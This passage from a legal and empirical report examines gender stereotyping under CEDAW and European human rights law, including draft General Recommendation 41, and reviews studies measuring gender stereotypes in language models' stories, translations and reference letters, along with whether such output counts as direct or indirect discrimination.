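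In *R.K.B. v. Turkey* (2012), a hair salon dismissed a married woman and defended the dismissal by alleging that she had relationships with men. According to her complaint, a manager had also threatened to spread rumours about her unless she signed away her claims. A labour court held that the employer had no valid reason to dismiss her but rejected her claim of sex discrimination, and the appeal court upheld the ruling without discussing that claim. The judges had considered her morals but not those of the male staff. The CEDAW Committee found that the proceedings rested on the belief that affairs are acceptable for men but not for women, and that Turkey had breached Article 5(a) and the Convention's provisions on discrimination and employment.

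R.K.B. had won on unfair dismissal, so the outcome at stake was narrower than it was for Vertido. The Committee objected largely to what the courts had left unchallenged. It said the Convention requires states to eliminate direct and indirect discrimination and to transform gender stereotypes, which it called "a root cause and consequence" of discrimination against women. It added that both state bodies and private actors can perpetuate such stereotypes.

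The European Convention on Human Rights has no equivalent of CEDAW's Article 5, so the European Court of Human Rights considers stereotypes as part of its ordinary discrimination test, usually when it assesses a government's reasons for treating people differently. Konstantin Markin was a radio intelligence operator in the Russian army and a divorced father whose three children lived with him. In 2005 he asked for three years' parental leave, but only servicewomen were entitled to it. Russia's Constitutional Court upheld the rule, citing the special role of mothers and the army's need for uninterrupted service.

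In *Konstantin Markin v. Russia* (2012), the Grand Chamber found, by 16 votes to one, that Russia had discriminated by granting parental leave to servicewomen but not to servicemen. It held that the perception of women as primary carers and men as primary breadwinners cannot by itself justify a difference in treatment. The government presented the rule as a favour to women, but the judges thought that it perpetuated stereotypes and damaged women's careers and men's family lives. The government also produced no research on how many servicemen would take the leave. The discrimination was direct, because the rule treated servicemen differently from servicewomen, and the stereotype mattered legally only because the government could not use it as a justification.

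*Carvalho Pinto de Sousa Morais v. Portugal* (2017) concerned a Portuguese woman left with nerve damage, constant pain and difficulty having sex after an operation in 1995. A court awarded her 80,000 euros for her suffering and 16,000 euros for domestic help. In 2014 the Supreme Administrative Court reduced the sums to 50,000 and 6,000 euros. It reasoned that she was already 50 and had two children at the time of the operation, that sex is less important at that age, and that she probably needed to look after only her husband.

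No Portuguese law treated women differently, so the discrimination had to lie in the judgment's reasoning. By five votes to two, the European Court of Human Rights found that the reduction rested on a traditional idea that female sexuality is essentially about having children. It pointed out that in two earlier malpractice cases about men in their fifties, Portuguese courts had awarded about 224,000 and 100,000 euros without asking whether the men were already fathers. The dissenting judges objected that discrimination requires a proper comparison, which two cases with different injuries did not provide. Two judgments are indeed a very small sample, but the majority relied mainly on the assumption that the Portuguese judges had written down, and used the men's cases as support. A stereotype in the text of a decision could thus largely take the place of a comparator.

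In *González and others ("Cotton Field") v. Mexico* (2009), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights described the creation and use of stereotypes as one of the causes and consequences of violence against women, particularly when they appear in the reasoning and language of the police. The case concerned three victims, aged 15, 17 and 20, whose bodies were found with those of five other women in a cotton field in Ciudad Juárez in November 2001. Men had been murdering women in large numbers in the city for years. When the families first reported the three missing, officials suggested that they had gone off with boyfriends, and did little. The Court held that Mexico had breached its duty to investigate without discrimination. It also said that where discrimination is structural, reparations should aim to change the situation, because restoring the families to their earlier position would only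 return them to discrimination.

In all five cases, the people who used the stereotype were judges, police officers or lawmakers with power over the applicant, and their words came with an acquittal, a refusal or a lower payment. The cases strongly support a claim by a woman whom an authority has judged by a stereotype, but they give much less support to one who has only read a stereotype.

### General Recommendation No. 41

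The CEDAW Committee began work on a general recommendation about stereotypes in February 2022. Three years later it held a public discussion, where Bandana Rana and Rhoda Reddock, the members who led the drafting, called on governments and organisations to contribute (UN Geneva, 2025). In February 2026 the Committee's chair, Nahla Haidar, said the revised draft was nearly complete, but she could only hope that the October session would take place because the UN was short of cash (Panafrican News Agency, 2026).

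The Committee issued a draft dated 4 March 2026. Experts discussed it at regional meetings, including one in Bangkok described in UN Women's *Five Asian solutions for new global guidance on dismantling gender stereotypes* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) was among the organisations that sent detailed edits in May. The Committee adopted the recommendation (CEDAW/C/GC/41) in October and launched it on 23 October. Ortego (2026), in *CEDAW at 45*, writes that the adopted text recognises the organised backlash against women's rights and reinforces transformative equality, meaning equality that requires changes to institutions and customs. Both themes were already in the draft. But the Committee could alter any of the draft's 61 paragraphs before adoption, so the draft is evidence of its thinking in March. Anyone relying on a particular sentence needs to check it against the adopted text.

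In the draft, the CEDAW Committee described stereotypes as generalised ideas, opinions, representations, images or classifications that project "a simplified, selective, or false picture" of the lives of women and men. The word "selective" matters for automated text because a hundred short biographies can each be accurate and still give a selective picture if the women's mention their children and the men's don't. Because the definition includes representations, it covers a text as well as the belief behind it. The Committee defined stereotyping separately, as ascribing characteristics or roles to individuals because of their "perceived membership" of a group. Under that definition, a chatbot that guesses from a first name that a user is a woman, and then suggests nursing as a career, has stereotyped the user even if the guess was wrong. The definition leaves open whether software itself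 can stereotype or whether the act belongs to whoever runs it.

The Committee reads Article 5(a) as requiring states to name, identify, challenge, dismantle and remedy stereotypes. Naming means finding out which stereotypes prevail, for which the Committee recommended surveys and statistics. Identifying means working out how a stereotype appears in practice and how it disadvantages women. Governments must then change the laws, practices or teaching that sustain the stereotype and provide a remedy for women whose rights it has impaired. The early steps clearly draw on Cook and Cusack, but the Committee adapts a method for analysing a single court dispute into a programme for governments. In education, for example, the draft would have states systematically audit textbooks for sexist language and stereotyped roles. Counting these across many books is the same kind of exercise as looking for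 patterns in a language system's output.

The Committee discussed artificial intelligence only briefly in the draft. It listed AI's rapid rise, along with climate change and pandemics, among the global challenges that affect stereotypes. In paragraph 32, it noted that stereotypes are prevalent in digital technology, including generative AI. It wrote that AI systems "reproduce and reinforce sex and gender specific biases" because they rely on human input, algorithmic design and feedback. It also expressed concern about "the discrimination built into this technology" and the small number of women who create it, and asked states to regulate the field.

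The word "reinforce" implies that the software does more than pass on what people already believe. The Committee gave no measurements of this effect, and its only footnote to the passage cites its own General recommendation No. 40. Paragraph 32 is therefore evidence of the Committee's view, but not of the size of the effect. The paragraph is also vague about the legal category. "Discrimination built into this technology" could mean that biased output is itself discrimination, or that it leads to discrimination when people use it.

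### Cause or form of discrimination

The CEDAW Committee has been inconsistent about how stereotypes relate to discrimination. In *R.K.B.* it called wrongful stereotyping a root cause and consequence of discrimination. In its concept note for the new recommendation, it described the harmful impact of stereotypes as a cause. UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, calls stereotyping a form of discrimination in a concept note on access to justice. The March draft combined these descriptions, calling stereotypes "a form, underlying condition, structural cause, and contributor".

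If a stereotype is a form of discrimination, Article 2 requires states to prohibit it and give women a legal remedy against it. If it is a cause, Article 5 requires states to reduce it, but a woman has a remedy only for the discrimination that follows. The definition of discrimination in Article 1 requires a distinction, exclusion or restriction. The belief that girls are bad at mathematics is none of these, but a teacher who acts on it by keeping a girl out of the advanced class has excluded her. A stereotype is therefore better described as a cause of discrimination, though stereotyping can be a form of it.

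The Committee could reply that stereotypes are a form of systemic discrimination, as it said elsewhere in the draft. That reply is coherent, but it helps an individual less than it seems to, because claims of systemic discrimination are hard to bring.

### Whether every stereotype is a violation

The draft's boldest claim is in paragraph 11, where the Committee considered that all gender stereotypes, including those people see as positive, "contribute to discrimination and therefore constitute a violation" of women's rights.

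The "therefore" in paragraph 11 of the draft is weak. Alcohol contributes to domestic violence, but a state does not breach the Convention merely by permitting its sale. The paragraph also abandons the 2013 study's distinction between a harmful stereotype and wrongful stereotyping, which would put a sentimental Mother's Day card in the same legal category as the reasoning in Vertido's trial. If every state is always in violation, finding a violation no longer helps decide which ones to deal with first. The draft also asks states to regulate the media without discussing freedom of expression, which other human rights treaties protect, and a ban on all stereotyped representations would cover many novels.

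The case for including positive stereotypes is stronger. The idea that women are naturally caring sounds like praise, but families and employers use it to justify leaving unpaid or badly paid care work to women. Völkerrechtsblog's *‘Women Are Mothers’ as the Worst Stereotype of All* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Frances Raday, who considered "the stereotyping of women exclusively as mothers and housewives" the most pervasive harmful cultural practice in the world. The Russian government relied on a flattering stereotype in *Markin* when it presented a restriction on fathers as respect for mothers, so a rule that excused such stereotypes would have excused that one.

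Some supporters of the recommendation wanted it to be more precise. UN Women (2026) reported comments from Caribbean feminists and academics, who accepted that benign-looking stereotypes can reinforce limiting roles but wanted a clearer distinction between harmful and non-harmful ones. The *Legal Experts' Opinion on Draft GR 41 on Gender Stereotyping* (2026), by scholars and advocates in the field, criticised the draft for not defining gender or stereotype and referred the Committee to Cook and Cusack's definitions. Cook and Cusack's approach would answer much of the criticism because it requires someone to identify the harm each time. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the draft but wanted it to recognise more explicitly that rigid stereotypes also harm men and boys, as Markin's case illustrates.

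A narrower version of paragraph 11 would be easier to defend. A state would breach the Convention when its own bodies rely on a stereotype, or when it knows a stereotype is damaging women's rights and takes no reasonable steps against it. This reading follows from the text of Articles 2 and 5 and explains the CEDAW cases. A stereotyped sentence from a chatbot would not be a violation in itself, but a government might breach the Convention if it were indifferent to millions of such sentences.

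### Sex, gender and the words of the Convention

Another dispute concerned the title of the recommendation. In its *Submission to CEDAW Committee on CEDAW GR 41 Gender Stereotypes* (2024), Women's Declaration International asked the Committee, on behalf of more than 38,000 signatories, to drop "gender stereotypes" and return to "sex stereotypes", which it described as the Convention's own language. For Women Scotland (2026), which campaigns on the basis that sex is biological and immutable, argued that the text must keep sex and gender distinct. In *Recomendación general n.º 41 de la CEDAW*, Alsalem (2026), commenting as the UN Special Rapporteur on violence against women and girls, wanted the new recommendation to correct the introduction of terms that had not been debated.

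CEDAW's Article 1 mentions sex but not gender. The phrase "sex stereotypes" is not in the Convention either. Articles 5(a) and 10(c) refer to stereotyped roles of men and women, and a social role is close to what most lawyers mean by gender. The Committee settled its position in 2010, when it interpreted the Convention in General recommendation No. 28 as covering gender-based discrimination as well as sex discrimination.

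The legal experts, by contrast, asked for the inclusion of trans and non-binary people. The draft already referred to lesbian, bisexual, transgender and intersex women and the violence they face for defying expectations. Ortego thinks the Committee has itself sometimes echoed the language of the backlash since 2022, and urges it not to retreat from its progress. This dispute changes little for most questions about automated text. A system that describes women as supportive does so based on a name, a pronoun or a photograph, and the words "perceived membership" cover that under any definition of woman.

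### Neutral measures

The request most directly relevant to indirect discrimination came from IWRAW Asia Pacific, a women's rights organisation based in Malaysia. Its *Commentary on CEDAW’s Draft General Recommendation 41 on gender stereotypes* (2026), written with input from groups including South Africa's Women's Legal Centre, asked the Committee to say that formally "neutral" measures may amount to indirect discrimination. The draft warned about laws that rest on stereotypes and laws meant to protect women that end up confining them, but it never used the term "indirect discrimination". Protective laws usually mention women explicitly, so most are not formally neutral.

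A neutral rule can depend on a stereotype without mentioning gender. The full-time pension rule assumes that workers have someone else at home to look after their children, but a government could answer a complaint under Article 5 by arguing that the rule has nothing to do with women's roles. That answer would be harder to give if the Committee stated explicitly that neutral rules can depend on stereotypes. Such a statement would also help a claimant argue that using one language system for everybody is a neutral practice that disadvantages women through the stereotypes in its output.

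The omission from the draft does not remove any protection. General recommendation No. 28 already defines indirect discrimination to include neutral practices, and a lawyer can read it together with Article 5. But she would have to make that connection herself and show a disadvantage as well as a stereotype.

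## Why do language systems produce gender stereotypes, and how strong is the pattern?

Language systems produce gender stereotypes because they learn which words tend to go together from human writing, which links women and men to different jobs and traits. Later training changes these links without removing them. The strength of the pattern depends on what researchers measure. Recent models portray workers in most jobs as women, often at rates above women's real share of the workforce, yet their ranking of jobs from most female to most male still largely matches people's stereotypes. They also use slightly different words in stories for girls and for boys, and they tend to choose the masculine when they translate from a language that has no "he" or "she".

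These stereotypes are output patterns, meaning regularities that show only across many outputs. One story about a female nurse is unremarkable, but a thousand stories with hardly any male nurses show that the system tends to portray nurses as women.

### How a model learns the pattern

Most language systems run on a large language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers first pretrain the model, which means adjusting it to give a high probability to the words that come next in a very large body of human text. If "nurse" and "she" often appear together in that text, the model gives "she" a higher probability after "nurse", without anyone having to write a rule about nurses.

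Companies rarely publish their training text, so outsiders can seldom check what a model learned from. OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched the first version's training text for 220 occupations, sampling 100,000 documents for each. Only 28 of the 220 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%. The pretrained model slightly exaggerated the shortage of women in its training text.

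A model at this stage only continues a text, which makes its associations easy to see. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) tested one such model, Apertus-8B, with the unfinished sentence "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a". After names like Lisa and Mary, the likely endings included "nurse" (about 18%) and "teacher" (about 16%). After names like Robert and Charles, the model continued with "professional" at a similar rate, and from there with jobs such as soccer player.

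Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. In this post-training, the model first imitates sample answers, then learns from pairs of answers in which human raters, or another model in their place, have preferred one to the other. Raters who dislike sexist answers will make such answers rarer, and their other preferences will also affect what the model writes. In the preference data for the first OLMo, Thaler and colleagues found an average gap between male and female words of 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. The model could therefore learn to write about women more often without being told to, and the finished version did so in most occupations.

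The clearest evidence on this step comes from OLMo 3, a later version of the same family. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested the model after pretraining and after each of three stages of post-training. They collected a total of 19,200 short life stories of workers in 15 occupations. For half of the stories, the prompt left out the worker's gender, so the model had to supply one. The odds that it wrote about a woman rose at every stage, to 2.31, 2.77 and finally 3.14 times those of the pretrained model. In a job where the pretrained model wrote about women half the time, odds 3.14 times as high would mean women in about 76% of stories.

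Post-training raised the number of women in almost every job but left the stereotypes about particular jobs in place. Secretaries and nurses were still the most likely to be women, and mechanics and carpenters the least. The odds of a carpenter being female were less than 1% of the odds for an artist.

It is not clear why the number rose. Gadhia and colleagues checked the sample answers used in the first stage and found only 7.7% more female words than male ones, while mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. Neither finding explains the change. Post-training also cannot fully explain it, because in a preliminary check the pretrained OLMo 3 already gave women more than their share of the US workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations. The first OLMo had done the opposite at the same stage, but the two teams used different prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

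### How the choice of words exaggerates it

A trained model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software then picks one. Suppose that after "the nurse said that" the model gives "she" a probability of 0.7 and "he" a probability of 0.3, ignoring all other words. Ordinary sampling draws words in proportion to their probabilities, so "she" appears 70% of the time.

Developers can change these probabilities with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. Squaring 0.7 for "she" and 0.3 for "he" gives 0.49 and 0.09, and rescaling raises the probability of "she" to 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. Some systems always choose the most likely word, so in this example they would never produce "he".

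| How the software picks | "she" | "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling (temperature 1) | 70% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 77% | 23% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0% |

Even if a model's probabilities exactly matched the real share of women among nurses, its output would overstate that share at any temperature setting below 1. Another common setting discards unlikely words. If the software keeps only the most likely words that together reach 90%, and "she" alone has 92%, the output will always use "she".

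In practice, this step seems to matter less than the arithmetic might suggest. Thaler and colleagues generated more than three million responses under four settings and found that the setting and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in how often women appeared. However, their lowest temperature was 0.7, where the exaggeration is still mild. Gadhia and colleagues, who went down to 0.2, found that each temperature rise of about 0.3 cut the odds of a woman appearing in their stories by 29%. This is consistent with a model that favors women, and does so more strongly at low temperatures. Occupation still had a far larger effect than temperature.

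### The older tests

Many of the figures in public debate come from models that few people still use. UNESCO's *Challenging systematic prejudices* (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2. One model was significantly more likely to link women's names with words like "home" and "children", and men's names with "executive" and "salary". When asked to complete sentences that began by mentioning a person's gender, Llama 2 produced sexist or misogynistic text about 20% of the time, including "The woman was regarded as the property of her husband."

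In June 2026, the UN News article *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals* (Carmo, 2026) reported, citing UN Women, that about one in five such completions from large language models were sexist. The number matches UNESCO's result for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. It is fair evidence of what a widely used model once wrote, but it does not describe language models in general and is a poor guide to those of 2026.

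An earlier experiment, reported in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek and colleagues, 2023), gave four models ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. The models were three to six times more likely to choose the job that fitted the gender stereotype. This skew was larger than the one in official job statistics or in people's perceptions of the jobs. The models overlooked the ambiguity 95% of the time, though they recognised it when the researchers pointed it out.

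### More women in the same order

The most visible change since then is that most characters in generated stories are now women. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the opening of a story about a character in each of 106 occupations. They ran every request 75 times in separate conversations, so that no story could influence the next, and inferred the character's gender from the name. Women typically made up between 65% and over 80% of a model's characters. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, and at least 80% were men in only five. GPT-2 XL, which predates this kind of post-training, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist.

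Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations from most female to most male and compared each model's ranking with one from US labour statistics and one from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. All ten models matched the ratings more closely than the statistics. This supports the view that models reproduce beliefs about jobs more than facts about them, but the gap was small for some models, including GPT-4o. The labour statistics also group related jobs together, such as "writers and authors", which alone could weaken their match with the models' rankings.

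A second improvement is that some systems avoid gender when the prompt doesn't indicate one. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-written animal stories, cites Gillespie's finding that leading models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided gendering the subject of an ambiguous story. Gillespie thought this was almost certainly a result of deliberate intervention.

In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote career essays about male and female subjects. With a neutral prompt, it gave stereotypically male occupations to 67.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women, and stereotypically female ones to hardly anyone. This is compatible with Chen's result because Chen and colleagues fixed the job and let the model choose the gender, while the essay study fixed the gender and let the model choose the job. A model can make most of its engineers women and also send most people into engineering.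 The equal treatment disappeared under a prompt meant to produce bias, with 93.5% of the women getting stereotypically female occupations and none getting a stereotypically male one.

### What persists in longer text

Counting characters does not measure how a text portrays them. When Gadhia and colleagues stated the worker's gender in the prompt, post-training made the stories about men much more varied. The gain for women was smaller after the first stage and no longer statistically significant after the later ones, so the finished model's stories about men were more varied than its stories about women. However, the pretrained model portrayed women slightly more favourably than men, and a university degree improved the portrayal more than twice as much as being a woman did.

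Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, changing only the storyteller, the family's country of origin and whether the child was a daughter or a son. They obtained 62,873 usable stories and counted words from published lists for agency (acting, achieving) and communion (warmth, relationships). After adjustment for the other conditions, agency words were 8.5% more frequent and communion words 6.7% less frequent in stories for sons than in stories for daughters. Words for assertiveness were 18.9% more frequent in stories for sons, and words for sociability were 14.4% less frequent.

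These percentages describe a very small difference in any one story. Before adjustment, agency words came to about 32 per thousand for daughters and 35 for sons. A 150-word story would therefore have about 4.8 for a daughter and 5.2 for a son, a difference no parent would notice. The consistency across models is more striking. All 15 models with enough usable stories differed in the same direction, and for 14 of them the difference was statistically significant. Word counts are a crude measure because they cover every character in the story. Three human reviewers also compared 50 pairs of stories, and their judgments matched the word counts better on some dimensions than on others.

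Short tests may miss this kind of difference. Muthukumarana and colleagues cite 2025 research by Lum and others that found no significant correlation between models' scores on standard bias tests and their bias in longer, realistic tasks such as writing bedtime stories. A developer can therefore report a better score on a short test even if the model's stories are as biased as before.

The same team also found that they could read the child's gender from the internal activity of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, while it processed the request. But swapping that activity between daughter and son prompts did not shift the wording more than random changes did. They therefore could not show that this information causes the difference in wording, at least at the points where they intervened.

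In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) used ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) to write 34,560 résumés for invented applicants in 54 occupations. They used 32 names, half of them women's, matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men, with 0.92 years less relevant experience and a graduation date 1.3 years later. When the model also generated the names and genders, the men were 1.3 years older than the women.

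US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, so the model did not copy its link between women and youth from the labour market. The census comparison is rough, because no data combine age and gender for individual occupations, but the experiment hardly depends on it, since only the names differed. Guilbeault and colleagues found the same link in online images and in nine older language models, which suggests that it comes from what people publish. The résumés date from June 2024, and a newer model might do better. When the same model scored the résumés, greater age helped men more than women, which becomes serious if an employer applies such scores to real applicants.

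The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models show fewer stereotypes. The University of Edinburgh's *Gendered by Design* tested 24 models on 71,000 sentences in 30 languages. In Polish, for example, "I vacuumed" has one form for a male speaker and another for a female one, so the form that a model treats as more likely shows which gender it associates with the activity. The models linked the feminine most strongly with beauty, empathy and neatness, and the masculine with toughness, strength, leadership and professionalism. Larger models showed these associations more strongly than smaller ones.

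Published tests also lag behind the newest models. *Once Upon a Bias* appeared in November 2026, but its results include models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3. How far the patterns hold in the strongest systems of late 2026 is an open question.

### Translation

Translation from some languages forces a choice of gender. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", and Finnish uses "hän". A translator working into English usually has to choose "he" or "she", and one working into Spanish or French also has to give most job titles a gender.

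Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, tested how systems translate 3,950 sentences from Persian, Turkish, Finnish, Indonesian, Estonian and Azerbaijani. In one Finnish example, a king is Muslim, a queen is Christian, and "hän" ("he" or "she") is helpful and kind, but nothing shows which of them "hän" refers to. Every system used masculine pronouns more often than feminine ones where a stereotype could influence the choice. In contexts of leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones.

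GPT-4 scored 89% on sentences where the context showed which pronoun to use, and close to zero where it did not. The low score is partly due to the marking, because the reference translation for an ambiguous pronoun was "one", as in "One is helpful and kind", which few English speakers would write. The preference for "he" over "she" does not depend on that choice. The figures are partly out of date because they come from a 2023 version of GPT-4.

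A test of newer systems found the same tendency. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2, Google Translate and several other systems translate 1,827 sentences about people in various jobs from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French. They then compared the gender of each job title with July 2025 figures from the Basque public employment service. The systems systematically preferred masculine forms. In a second test, some models also translated into Basque slightly better when the person in the sentence was a man.

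Two things other than stereotypes could produce much of this pattern. First, Spanish and French conventionally use the masculine for a person whose gender is unknown, and 60% of the Spanish sentences in the second test already did so. A careful human translator might do the same. Second, Murillo and colleagues ran several of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4, at temperature 0, which means always taking the most likely word. A model that only slightly favored the masculine for some job would then use it every time. Ordinary users of a translation tool are in much the same position, because they normally see a single answer.

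This may also help to explain why models can write mostly about women in stories but produce mostly men in translations. A story prompt leaves the character's gender open, and post-training has pushed such choices towards women, while a translation has to follow a source text and a grammatical convention. Whatever the cause, a finding about one task is weak evidence about another, even for the same company's models.

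### Which yardstick

A researcher needs a standard of comparison to call any of these outputs biased. Suppose women hold 20% of a country's engineering jobs, and a model writes 100 stories, each about one engineer. If 20 of the engineers are women, the output matches the workforce but falls short of equal shares, which would require 50. A government trying to interest girls in engineering might prefer 80, which meets neither standard.

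Judging a model against equal shares of women and men can lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it against the real workforce. Thaler and colleagues measured how far the first OLMo was from an even split. In architecture and engineering, post-training reduced the average distance from 38 percentage points to 20. In healthcare support, it increased the distance from 2 points to 37, which is much worse by the standard of equal shares. But women do most of these jobs in the United States, so by the standard of the real workforce, the pretrained model's nearly even split was wrong.

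The real share of women in a job varies by country and year, which makes it a less objective standard than it sounds. Murillo and colleagues used Basque figures because American ones would have told them little about the Basque Country, but a chatbot has users in many countries. Gadhia and colleagues, who used US figures, said that they were a reference point and not a target. One legal objection to using them as a target is that Article 5 of CEDAW obliges states to change stereotyped roles, while a standard based on today's division of labour treats those roles as correct. Equal shares fit that duty better, though they may mislead a reader who wants to know what the workforce looks like.

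When a question has a right answer, researchers can compare a model's mistakes across genders. *Generalizing Fairness to Generative Language Models via Reformulation of Non-discrimination Criteria* (Sterlie, Weng and Feragen, 2024) adapts three standards from older work on automated decisions. Independence requires that gender make no difference to the output, such as the profession a model gives someone. Separation requires equal error rates for each gender. In the paper's test, a nurse and a doctor give different answers to a medical exam question, the prompt adds that "she" or "he" is right, and the model must identify that person. Under separation, the model should be as accurate about female doctors as about male ones. Sufficiency requires that when the model picks the doctor, it is right equally often for either gender.

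In general, a system cannot satisfy independence, separation and sufficiency at once. Suppose 80% of a hospital's nurses are women, and a system describes every nurse correctly. It satisfies separation and sufficiency because it makes no errors about anybody, but it fails independence because it describes most of the nurses as women.

The tests of the bedtime stories and résumés use a simpler standard. They change only the gender and check whether the text changes. This method needs no labour statistics and comes closest to the legal idea of a comparator, but the career essays in *Contaminated Collaboration* show its weakness. Under the neutral prompt, the model passes because it treated women and men identically, giving both mostly male-typed careers. The CEDAW Committee's 2004 warning about measures "inadvertently modelled on male lifestyles" describes that outcome well, and a test that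 only swaps the gender would never detect it.

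## Would a stereotyped output be direct or indirect discrimination?

Whether a stereotyped output is direct or indirect discrimination depends mainly on what the system reacts to. If a letter-writing system gets two CVs that differ only in the name, Anna or Adam, and praises Adam more, that is probably direct discrimination. If a system writes less favourably about anyone with a career break, the discrimination is usually indirect, because women take such breaks more often than men. The hardest case is a translation system that calls every doctor "he" when the source text is gender-neutral, because it treats all doctors alike but is wrong only about the women.

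Lawyers disagree about whether stereotyped outputs are direct or indirect discrimination, and courts have given little guidance. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) found hardly any case law on discrimination and AI.

### What depends on the label

In EU law, a company can try to justify an indirectly discriminatory rule, but it generally cannot justify direct sex discrimination. Directive 2006/54 permits direct discrimination only on narrow listed grounds, mainly where a job genuinely requires a woman or a man, a test that *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) calls a high bar. The Court of Justice was also strict in the insurance case *Test-Achats* (2011), ruling against premiums that depend on gender even though gender helps insurers predict claims. An employer whose software discriminates directly would therefore gain little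 by proving that the software is accurate or cheap.

What Anna has to prove also depends on whether her claim is direct or indirect. In a direct claim, she must show that her sex was a reason for the weaker letter, but she does not need the evidence about women as a group that an indirect claim requires.

Outside the EU, classifying discrimination as direct or indirect has different consequences. The European Court of Human Rights considers a government's reasons even when the discrimination is direct, as it did for the Russian army's parental leave rule. In the United States, direct discrimination requires intent or an explicit classification by sex, so most scholars have treated biased software as a matter of disparate impact. According to Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, European law does not require intent, which leaves much more room to argue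 that biased software discriminates directly.

### Two letters from one CV

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, ran an experiment very like scenario (a) on two early systems, ChatGPT and the small open model Alpaca. They made a male and a female version of each of a set of Wikipedia biographies and asked for reference letters, getting 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca. Software then classified the sentences by formality, positive tone and agency (also measured in the bedtime-story study).

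The clearest difference was in agency. In both systems, men's letters had a larger share of agentic sentences, a gap that chance would almost never produce. ChatGPT also wrote more positively about men, and Alpaca more formally. From the same biography, ChatGPT described the woman as "great to work with" and the man as "a standout in the industry". Both systems added details that were not in the biographies, and those about women were even less agentic than the women's letters as a whole. The main figures show how certain these gaps are, not how large, and ChatGPT wrote the examples used to train the agency classifier.

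A second experiment on an early ChatGPT had more mixed results. Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, generated 1,400 letters using 200 popular American names. Women's names drew more communal or doubt-raising language for four of the six prompts. But whether men's or women's names drew more achievement language depended on the prompt, and letters for women's names usually scored higher on "clout", a measure of status and confidence.

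The pattern is much weaker in a newer model. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.0 in October 2025 with 30 pairs of prompts for applicants to surgical training, which differed only in the name (Hannah or Eric) and the pronouns. Agentic words made up 2.11% of Hannah's letters and 2.15% of Eric's, and communal words 0.86% and 0.88%. Neither gap was significant, but Hannah's letters contained more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication. When both applicants were named Alex and only the pronouns differed, the woman's letters had about 1.5 more "prosocial" words per letter, such as "loyal".

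Even these remaining gaps may be accidental. Mao and colleagues compared about 30 measures each time, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would differ by chance alone. None of the four gaps would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. But 30 pairs are too few to reveal a small difference, so the test does not show that the letters are equal. Scenario (a) describes the systems of 2023 better than ChatGPT-5.0.

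Even where the letters differ, Anna has to show that hers is less favourable, and "great to work with" is praise. Her best argument is that employers value agentic language more, a claim Wan and colleagues take from earlier research on human-written letters. Which sex is disadvantaged can also depend on what the model is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, given identical CVs, language models were more likely to hire the woman but recommended paying her less. On those results, Adam could complain about the hiring and Anna about the pay.

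### The argument for direct discrimination

Lawyers have generally treated algorithmic bias mainly as indirect discrimination. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that this is legally mistaken and undesirable, because some forms of bias in widely used algorithms might be direct discrimination. They do not deny that indirect discrimination law has an important role.

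Their argument relies on older cases in which nobody was hostile to the people who were disadvantaged. In a 2009 case about admissions to a Jewish school in London, which Kelly-Lyth quotes in training slides, the UK Supreme Court said that direct discrimination can arise when the ground for a decision is inherently racial, "however worthy or benign the motive". It can also arise when the decision-maker's reason is subjectively racial. The same distinction applies to sex.

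The main EU example of an inherently discriminatory ground is *Dekker v Stichting Vormingscentrum Voor Jong Volwassenen* (1990). A Dutch training centre considered Elisabeth Dekker suitable for a job but turned her down because she was pregnant, and the rules on sick pay would have made her absence expensive. There were no male candidates. The Court of Justice reasoned that only women can be refused a job for being pregnant, so the refusal was direct discrimination, and the centre's financial loss could not justify it.

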